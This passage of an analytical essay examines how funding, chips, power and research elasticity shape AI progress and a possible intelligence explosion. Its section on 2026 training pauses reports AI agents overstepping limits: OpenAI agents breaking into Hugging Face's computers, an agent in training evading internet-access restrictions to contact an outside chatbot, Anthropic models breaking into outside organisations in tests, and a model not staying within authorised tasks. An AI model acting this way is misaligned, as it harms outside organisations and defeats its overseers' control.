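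Power can take even longer to secure than chips. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that buyers of large transformers were waiting more than two years for delivery in 2025. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, power plants that came online in the United States in 2023 had typically taken about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. That figure is for plants that supply the grid, not data centres that draw from it, but a new data centre may need a new plant as well as its own connection.

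Developers can pay to avoid some of this delay. xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work in 2024, using an existing factory building and portable gas turbines. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. But paying for upgrades does not oblige a grid operator to connect a site sooner. In June 2026 federal energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

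Local residents can also stop a fully funded project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that companies cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Some developers may have moved to other sites, which would preserve some of the capacity but delay it.

Over several years, money does increase supply. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, because companies ordered chips and built factories earlier. That is still slower than the fivefold annual growth in computing power used by the largest training runs, which can continue only if the runs last longer or take a rising share of the world's chips.

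Funding could also become a tighter limit than chip supply again. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. If investors or customers provide less money than Anthropic expects in 2027, it may have to give up capacity it could have used in 2028. A chip shortage today is therefore poor evidence that losing funding would be harmless.

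### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers also stopped some work for reasons that had little to do with money or chips. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of these decisions, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

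OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent in training evaded limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they involved tools. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

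Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do. The company had raised $122 billion in March, so a lack of cash was probably not the reason. OpenAI may have had other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits or new regulation, but more funding would not have removed those either.

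Pausing training can be expensive even when it saves electricity, because developers have to pay for much of their rented compute whether they use it or not. At $50 billion a year, leaving all of OpenAI's compute idle for two weeks would waste about $1.9 billion. OpenAI's August pause probably cost much less, because it covered only some training and the company could use the chips for other work.

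Money can shorten a pause by paying for security engineers and more testing, but it can't guarantee that the engineers will find a reliable way to control the model. A well-funded developer also has reason to avoid long pauses if its competitors keep going. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow development unilaterally. He also still expected a 6.2 version of Astra from OpenAI, so the shelved release had not convinced him that the company would pause for long.

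## How much faster research goes with more funding

Premise 3 of the components argument holds that governments fund each part of AGI at a level where more money would add little. Testing it requires an estimate of how much faster research goes when its budget grows. A simple model makes the pace of research proportional to funding raised to a power:

pace ∝ funding^λ

The exponent λ is the funding elasticity. At λ = 0.5, one percent more money makes research about half a percent faster. The table shows the pace of research after a change in funding, as a multiple of the present pace:

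| λ | Funding halved | Funding × 2 | Funding × 10 | Funding × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 5.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

Funding here means all the money a field receives, public and private. Premise 3 needs λ to be close to zero.

### Why the pace lags behind the budget

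One reason λ is usually below 1 is that research teams duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has ten equally promising ideas and each team picks one at random. Ten teams will test 6.5 different ideas on average, and twenty will test 8.8. Twice as many teams therefore test only 35 percent more ideas, which corresponds to λ = 0.43. Some duplication is useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes. Duplication is probably more common among companies, which keep many results secret, than among grant holders, who usually publish.

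Some steps also have to happen in order. A researcher can't study the results of a training run before it has finished. Suppose a fifth of a project's time goes on steps that money can't shorten, and the time for the rest is inversely proportional to the budget. Ten times the money makes the project 3.6 times as fast, fifty times makes it 4.6 times as fast, and no budget can make it more than five times as fast. The value of λ is 0.55 for the tenfold increase but only 0.39 for the fiftyfold one, so a single value is at best an approximation over a limited range. Tomasik points out that human engineering projects have shown diminishing returns as they added workers. He expects computers to divide work more easily than people do, but still with some overhead.

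The supply of specialists is limited too, so part of a bigger budget goes into higher pay. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used American survey data on earnings to show that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignored this effect might overstate the benefits of research funding by 30 to 50 percent. If such an estimate of λ were 0.6, the corrected value would be between 0.40 and 0.46.

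Public money can also crowd out private research by raising pay. In AI, private money now probably crowds out public research more than the reverse. OpenAI alone spent over four times as much on research and development in 2025 as the federal government budgeted for AI research, so company hiring affects salaries more than grants do, and each grant pays for fewer university researchers.

### Tomasik's guess

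Tomasik suspected that AI research could go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times the funding. If a tenfold speedup takes 50 times the funding, λ is log 10 ÷ log 50, or 0.59. If it takes ten times the funding, λ is 1. These values are minimums because he wrote "at least".

The guess that fifty times the funding would make research ten times faster is optimistic. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold speedup would take 100 times the funding, and at λ = 0.3 it would take more than 2,000 times. In the example with steps that money can't shorten, fifty times the funding would be enough only if those steps took up at most about 8 percent of the time.

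Tomasik offered the guess as a reason an intelligence explosion might happen, since progress may depend on the total hours that people or machines put into research. But elsewhere in the same essay, he imagines that an arms race like the Cold War might multiply AI funding by 10 or perhaps 50, and doubts that fifty times as much hardware would matter very much. He also doubts that there would be enough AI specialists to recruit quickly, because people from other quantitative fields would need years of experience before they had cutting-edge ideas.

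These reservations are compatible with Tomasik's guess if it refers to a long period, but he doesn't say how long. He also gives no data to support the guess.

### What researchers expected from halved funding

AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), comes closer to measuring λ. It was sent to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 738 replied. Each person received a random selection of the questions. One question asked them to imagine that AI research in universities and companies had received half as much funding over the past decade, so that a laboratory with $20 million a year would have had $10 million. The median respondent thought AI capabilities would have progressed 35 percent less.

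At 65 percent of the actual pace, ten years of progress would have taken more than fifteen. The corresponding λ solves 0.5^λ = 0.65, which gives 0.62. AI Impacts asked about four other inputs as well:

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
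| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The answers on researchers and funding are consistent. Halving researcher effort gives an elasticity of 0.42, and halving funding should slow research more because funding also pays for computers.

Respondents' answer on hardware is harder to reconcile with their answer on funding. If hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, computers would have been four times as expensive at the end of the period and about twice as expensive on average. A laboratory with an unchanged budget could have bought about half as much computing power and kept all its staff. That should harm progress less than halving the budget for both computing and staff, but the median respondent expected it to do much more harm. Respondents may have been thinking of wider benefits of cheap hardware, such as the data people create with phones and computers,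 or they may not have worked through the numbers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey on the same inputs, with 2,778 respondents. Respondents again thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would reduce progress most. They thought researcher effort and algorithms mattered least, which puts funding in between. In 2022, respondents had ranked algorithms above funding. Grace and colleagues got many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 percent for funding would mean that a laboratory with half its budget made no progress.

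AI Impacts published a fourth edition in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on it, gives no new figure for funding but shows how sensitive such surveys are to wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Researchers at frontier companies, who see most directly what a larger research budget achieves, were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through publications and these companies now publish less.

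The estimate of 0.62 is therefore rough, and it comes from a question about funding cuts. If laboratories pay for their most promising projects first, doubling a budget adds less than halving it takes away, so λ is lower for increases than for cuts. But researchers with half the funding would have spent more of the decade on easier problems and made up part of the loss, so an estimate based on the whole decade may understate how much a cut slows work on any given problem.

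### Rising effort for constant progress

If λ were 0.59 and nothing else changed, a field whose funding tripled every year would be progressing about 25 times as fast after five years. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing at roughly that rate, but few people would claim that AI progress is 25 times as fast as it was five years ago. Perhaps λ is much lower, or perhaps the problems have become harder, so that much of the extra money went into maintaining the old pace.

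The best-known evidence that problems get harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020 by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided research spending by the pay of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could employ, then compared that number with the rate of progress. For computer chips, they found that research productivity had fallen eighteenfold since the early 1970s, which is the result Thorstad uses to argue against the intelligence explosion. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence of the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

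Chip progress got no faster with 18 times the effort, but the problems also got harder as the field advanced. λ measures what more money would achieve at a given moment, so this result doesn't show that λ is zero. The extra researchers could have made a large difference. If chip makers tackled today's problems with the effort of the early 1970s, they would progress at less than a quarter of the actual pace if λ was 0.5, and at an eighteenth of it if λ was 1. Models of an intelligence explosion account for how quickly problems get harder through a separate quantity, r, the returns to research effort.

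Rising difficulty also limits how long a single increase in funding helps. Suppose a field's funding doubles overnight and then goes on growing at its old rate. Research speeds up, reaches harder problems sooner, and gradually slows back to its usual pace. In a simple model where only funding drives progress, the field's lead over its old schedule ends up equal to the time its funding would have taken to double anyway. This holds for any λ above zero, because the new budget follows the same path as the old one, just one doubling time earlier. The lead is less than eight months if funding was already tripling every year, and about nine years if it was growing by 8 percent a year, as federal AI research funding did in fiscal 2025.

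In practice the gain would be smaller, since cheaper chips and discoveries in other fields would not arrive any sooner. But a one-off funding increase should bring more lasting benefit to a field funded by slowly growing grants than to one where companies are already expanding rapidly.

### The first year and later years

λ also depends on how much time the money has had to take effect. Take again the case in which every AI developer doubles its budget while the supply of chips can rise by only 10 percent, and suppose that the same limit applies to trained researchers. Research then goes at most 10 percent faster in the first year, so λ is no more than 0.14.

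After five years, universities have trained more people and chip makers have built more factories. If the supply of both inputs is then 80 percent higher than it would have been, λ could be as high as 0.85. Duplicated work lowers both figures. If duplication makes the pace of research proportional to these inputs raised to the power 0.7, λ is about 0.1 in the first year and 0.6 after five. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an increase in funding can look nearly useless at first even if it is very effective within a few years.

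The length of the short run depends on which input is scarce. It lasts as long as it takes to train specialists if talent is the limit, or until there are more chips or researchers learn to design faster experiments if experiments are. In a CSET survey, more AI researchers named talent than compute as important to a project's success and as a priority if they had more funding. But when Forethought interviewed researchers about a scenario with advanced AI for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most said that the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. The answers are compatible because advanced AI could do much of the work that now needs scarce researchers, while experiments would still need chips and time.

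Funding cuts probably slow research sooner than increases speed it up. A laboratory can dismiss half its researchers in a month, but it can't train enough new ones to double its staff in that time. The field loses little if other laboratories hire the dismissed researchers and rent the chips they used, but if funding is cut across the whole field, no other laboratory can do this.

### What premise 3 can claim

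For increases in funding that last several years, a λ between 0.3 and 0.7 seems reasonable. The survey suggests a value in the upper part of this range, while duplicated work and rising pay make the lower part plausible. Even at 0.3, doubling a field's funding makes its research 23 percent faster. Funding therefore has diminishing returns, but premise 3 is wrong if it means that research no longer responds to money.

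Premise 3 may be nearly true of public money for a different reason, which is that the sums are small beside private spending. Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $100 billion a year on AI research and the US government adds $4.2 billion, enough to double its AI research budget. Total funding rises by 4.2 percent. At λ = 0.6, research goes 2.5 percent faster, which saves about nine days a year. By this calculation, another $4.2 billion from investors would have the same effect.

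The calculation treats all AI research as one field and every dollar as equally useful. If a neglected part of AI received $20 million a year, mostly from grants, another $20 million a year would make research on it 23 to 62 percent faster over the same range of λ. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for the parts of AGI that companies already fund heavily, where an ordinary increase in grants would change the pace by a few percent at most, and least plausible for the parts they neglect.

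## How funding enters the pace of an intelligence explosion

An AI company that had fully automated its research would no longer need to hire human researchers. It could run AI researchers on its chips, and each improvement in the software would let the same chips run more of them. The larger workforce would then find further improvements.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and in tests AI models used about half a million tokens on up to eight hours of research work. Dividing the first by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

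Funding affects the pace of an intelligence explosion through the chips bought before it starts. With half as many chips, OpenAI could still run ten million automated researchers, so an earlier funding shortfall would not leave it short of them. The remaining question is how much more slowly the smaller workforce would make progress.

### A model of fully automated research

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and let K be the compute that runs them. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to K × A, and the model raises it to the power λ to allow for duplicated work. It also divides by A^β, where β is how fast research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Together these give

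growth rate of A = k · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. Ord derives the same equation from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. If money buys only compute, and chip prices don't change, λ is the funding elasticity.

Suppose the software doubles. Twice as many AI researchers speed up research by a factor of 2^λ, while the harder problems slow it by a factor of 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Compute does not appear in this condition.

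Compute does affect the speed. Because K^λ multiplies the growth rate at every level of A, having m times as much compute cuts the time to any given level by a factor of m^λ. At λ = 0.5, ten times the compute makes the whole process 3.2 times as fast. The table follows ten doublings of the software, roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes six months with the original compute:

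| β | r | Compute | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | Original | 6.0 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | × 10 | 1.9 months | 1.0 month | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | Original | 6.0 months | 11.2 months | 84 months |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | × 10 | 1.9 months | 3.5 months | 26 months |

In this model, money determines the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates. Speed can still matter more than acceleration. With ten times the compute, a project with r below 1 finishes its ten doublings in 26 months, well before a project with r above 1 and the original compute. The accelerating project would overtake it only after about 18 doublings. Forecasts for the next two or three years should therefore give as much weight to the stock of chips as to r.

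If r is below 1, software progress gradually fades after a single increase in funding, because compute stays fixed at its new level. If funding keeps growing and compute grows at a steady rate, software settles into steady growth at r/(1 − r) times that rate. At r = 0.5 the two rates are equal, so tripling compute each year keeps software tripling each year. Spending can sustain progress for as long as it keeps growing, but progress will not accelerate unless spending grows at an increasing rate.

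These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that AI performs every research task and that all chip time goes to running AI researchers, with none left for experiments or training. They also assume that many mediocre researchers are as good as a few brilliant ones, and that λ and β stay the same however good the software becomes, although Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

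The model also lets every improvement take effect immediately. Ord points out that a trip round the loop can actually take seconds when an AI rewrites the program that directs it, months when it improves the initial training of the next model, and decades when it develops a successor to today's chip-printing machines. He doubts that any of these times can shrink to nearly zero. If every trip takes at least three months and at best doubles the software, software can't grow more than sixteenfold a year, whatever the budget. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while AI is shortening the loop, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. More compute might start the steady phase sooner without making growth much faster during it.

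### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be enough for acceleration. The estimates are very uncertain, since only one of the three 90 percent intervals lies entirely above 1 and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

To estimate how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start from today's pace, with software improvements doubling the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

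The value of λ in this calculation looks suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord limits λ to 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. It also implies that ten times the compute would make the process 25 times as fast and cut the 17 months to three weeks, which is implausible because one large training run takes longer than that.

If λ is instead 0.6, close to the value implied by the survey of AI researchers, and r is still about 1.4, progress still accelerates but takes about three years to become ten times as fast. The software also has to improve about a millionfold first, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation, and it might reach a limit before then. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore compatible with both an abrupt explosion and a fairly gradual one.

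Funding may also have inflated the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips, perhaps below 1. Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill used paper authorship to count researchers, which misses people who work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r.

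### When some research still needs people

An AI company would reach full automation gradually, if at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the stage when AI can do some research tasks but not others. It separates efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform.

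Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

In this model, money for chips becomes more useful as AI becomes able to do more of the research tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in Tadepalli's main calculation. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute can raise research capacity to only about 6 times what the human researchers achieve alone. The limit rises to about 35 times when AI can do three quarters of the tasks and to about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. The same chips could therefore achieve little at first and a great deal a few years later, if AI can do more of the tasks by then.

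Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each kind of progress. For efficiency, he divides the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research staff and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. He estimates that each doubling automates around 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, and after removing the part due to more compute, he gets 3.45. Efficiency is thus the more likely obstacle, although both 95 percent intervals include values below 1.

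Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

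When Tadepalli drew the inputs to his own model at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are poor and come from the past. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. His model keeps compute fixed and covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so it leaves open whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion.

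### If experiments have to grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu estimated how well computing power and researchers substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher, and they did. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which suggests that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

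Their other calculation gives the opposite answer. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current one, so this calculation counts how many such experiments a company can run. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, which leads to an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

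Neither estimate is reliable, since there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute. This in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but if its model were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much.

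Whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements is crucial for funding. If they are substitutes, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is possible when r exceeds 1. If they are complements, such an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

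Suppose a company can afford ten near-frontier experiments a year. If the next frontier model needs five times as much compute and the research budget stays the same, the company can afford only two. Better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more efficient in the same proportion. Adding a million AI researchers wouldn't increase the number of experiments the company can afford either.

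In that case, progress can keep its present pace only if spending continues. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the number of experiments has to grow 2.4-fold a year to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. Chips supply part of this growth by giving 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, but the budget for experiments still has to rise 1.7-fold a year if frontier models stay the same size, and 3.4-fold if they double in size every year. The budget would have to rise even faster for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.25 produced an explosion in the simple model, but here it cannot produce one unless budgets grow.

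AI could escape this limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the full size were as informative as a full-scale one, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. A one-off gain would only postpone the problem, but if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, their improvement could replace some of the spending. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Small tests can still be misleading because some methods work only at large scale, and nobody has enough data to say how common this is.

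### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI companies report that their systems do a fast-growing share of the work. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. But the systems still have serious weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

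None of these figures shows how much faster research is going. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff thought it made them about four times as productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, and a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that it slowed them down.

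Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether the loop can already sustain acceleration on its own. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. To gain one more point with the same training compute, a developer needs algorithms that are about 15 percent better. Research inputs and algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests r is about 1. Each new point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 15 percent, or progress will slow as problems get harder.

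Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. The true figure is probably below 9 percent, both because staff overestimate the gain and because AI that makes people faster does not give them more chips for their experiments. But the effect of each point is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

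This test leaves out the financial loops, in which better AI attracts money that pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add these to the research loop and require the combined strength to exceed 1. At 9 percent per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the financial loops would have to supply the other 0.4. For a single company, more training compute alone could supply that if each point of capability raised the company's budget by about 6 percent.

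AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, or very roughly 9 percent per point over this period. On these numbers, private money could already be enough to turn steady progress into accelerating progress. But if AI only doubled research productivity, the research loop would have a strength of about 0.3, and budgets would have to rise by 11 percent per point to reach the threshold for acceleration. Some of the revenue came from late adopters rather than from better models, and the companies would push up chip prices if they all bought more. The evidence is too weak to say whether the combined loops have passed the threshold.

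Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so this loop depends heavily on what investors expect. If investors lost confidence, the loop could break even while the models were improving.

### Software, chips and factories

Funding would affect an intelligence explosion that required new chips differently from one driven by software. A developer can use better software almost at once, but better chips must first be manufactured. Ord says AI could speed up chip progress by designing better chips for existing factories or by inventing new manufacturing tools and processes. The first is faster, but both require paying for production and waiting for it to finish.

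The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff showed in 1985 how quickly such a loop could run in theory. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and speeds become infinite after four years. Ord points out that each doubling has in fact required more labour and capital than the last, and that there is a limit to how quickly a factory can start making a new kind of chip.

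More money can make each step larger without making it much shorter. If a chip factory takes two to three years to build, a company that builds ten at once gets ten times as many chips but waits just as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that a software-driven explosion would make progress ten times as fast in 17 months, before a factory ordered on the first day could produce any chips.

The two routes can reinforce each other. Chan and colleagues report a theoretical result by Davidson and others that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. AI might also speed up factory construction by improving the robots that do the work. Until it does, an explosion that needs new factories would take years and be very sensitive to the cost of capital. It could also stall if investment grew faster than the economy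 funding it.

Public funding probably matters more on this slower route. A government can subsidise chip factories and power plants, and it can also approve them faster, which money alone cannot do. By contrast, if subsidies gave the leading developers 10 percent more compute before a software-driven explosion began, the explosion would run only about 5 percent faster at λ = 0.5.

### A surge of money at human level

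In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave another reason to expect money to speed up an explosion. He described the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He expected the effort to multiply once an AI reached roughly human level, partly because investors and governments would see its value and spend far more on it. Progress would then jump even before the AI contributed much itself.

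Tomasik replied that the surge would come earlier and that multiplying funding by 50 would have a modest effect. At λ = 0.5, that much funding would make research about seven times as fast, which is a large change within a year but unremarkable over a decade. In the model of automated research, 50 times the compute supports as many AI researchers as 5.6 doublings of the software, which would take about two years at the current pace.

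Tomasik was right that funding would surge before AI reached human level. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year, which implies an increase of about 27-fold between 2023 and 2026. Investors funded this while people still had to direct most AI research, so much of the surge that Bostrom expected at human level has already happened.

Another fiftyfold increase in spending would be very hard to achieve. The four largest American investors in data centres plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, and fifty times that is more than $36 trillion, which exceeds the yearly output of the American economy. Even if the money could be raised, most of it would go into higher chip prices.

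A developer could still quickly get some extra compute for research by taking it from customers. Judging by how OpenAI and Anthropic recently divided their compute, moving all of it to research would roughly double OpenAI's research compute and increase Anthropic's by about half. At λ = 0.5, research would go 1.4 times as fast at OpenAI and 1.2 times as fast at Anthropic, but both companies would lose nearly all their revenue.

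A bigger jump is possible if investors back one company and it outbids its rivals. A developer with a tenth of the available chips could in principle get ten times as many, which would make its research about three times as fast. However, its rivals would have contracts for many of those chips and strong reasons to keep them. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for a single project than for the whole field, since the rivals would lose the chips that the leader gained.

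Investors' early spending would still speed up a later explosion. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing capacity as two years before. At λ = 0.5, an explosion that began with the larger capacity would run about four times as fast as one that began with the smaller capacity and equally good software. Early spending makes a sudden jump in funding less likely, but it also reduces the funding needed at the start of an explosion.

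Governments have more room than companies for a late surge in spending because they have spent less so far. Fifty times the federal budget for AI research would be about $210 billion a year, less than a third of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. A government could afford that in an emergency, though it would be competing with the companies for the same chips.

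## What a government crash programme could add

The strongest case for public money is a crash programme, in which a state spends on AI as the United States once spent on the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. A government can tax a whole economy and doesn't have to earn the money back, so it can accept costs that would deter investors. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, was supposed to cost about $148 million over three years but cost $2.2 billion over five. By early 1944 congressional leaders had in effect agreed to fund it without limit, although they knew almost nothing about it. The project also built factories for two different bomb fuels, because nobody knew which would be easier to produce.

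### The bomb, the Moon and the data centres

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, finds that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in their most expensive years. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, convert such shares into today's dollars, but their 0.8 percent for the Moon landing covers all of NASA. The Congressional Budget Office gives a broader yardstick, federal spending on all research and development at its peak in 1964.

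| | Share of US GDP | Same share today |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| All federal research and development, 1964 | Almost 2% | About $600 billion |
| Four companies' planned investment, 2026 | 2.4% | $730 billion |

A programme on the scale of the atomic bomb would cost a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest this year. Stine puts the combined cost of the bomb and the Moon landing at $120 billion in 2008 prices, or roughly $180 billion now. The four companies invest that much in three months.

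Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are spending a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. This is probably true, but the source they cite doesn't show it. In a blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?* (2025), the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts spending on AI infrastructure at 1.6 percent of GDP, the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent and Apollo at 0.7 percent, so the two programmes' combined share equals AI's.

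Both historical figures also look too high. Tunguz says they cover only the peak year, but his $36 billion for the Manhattan Project is close to its entire cost in today's money, and his Apollo figure appears to include the rest of NASA. With Stine's figures, the two peaks add up to 0.8 percent. The companies' investment in 2026 is three times that, so the claim would hold even if half of the money went abroad or to things other than AI.

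If the government added $244 billion a year to the companies' $730 billion, total investment would rise by a third. With a funding elasticity λ between 0.3 and 0.7, research would go 9 to 22 percent faster after suppliers had a few years to respond. In the first year, most of the money would probably go into higher chip prices. If private investment kept growing by 60 percent a year, the companies would add the same sum themselves in about seven months.

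A government could spend far more than this in a war. American defence spending reached 37.8 percent of GDP in 1944, and Tunguz calculates that the same share today would be $11.5 trillion. No supplier could produce that value of chips within a few years.

### A proposal without a price

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known call for a crash programme. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China did. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

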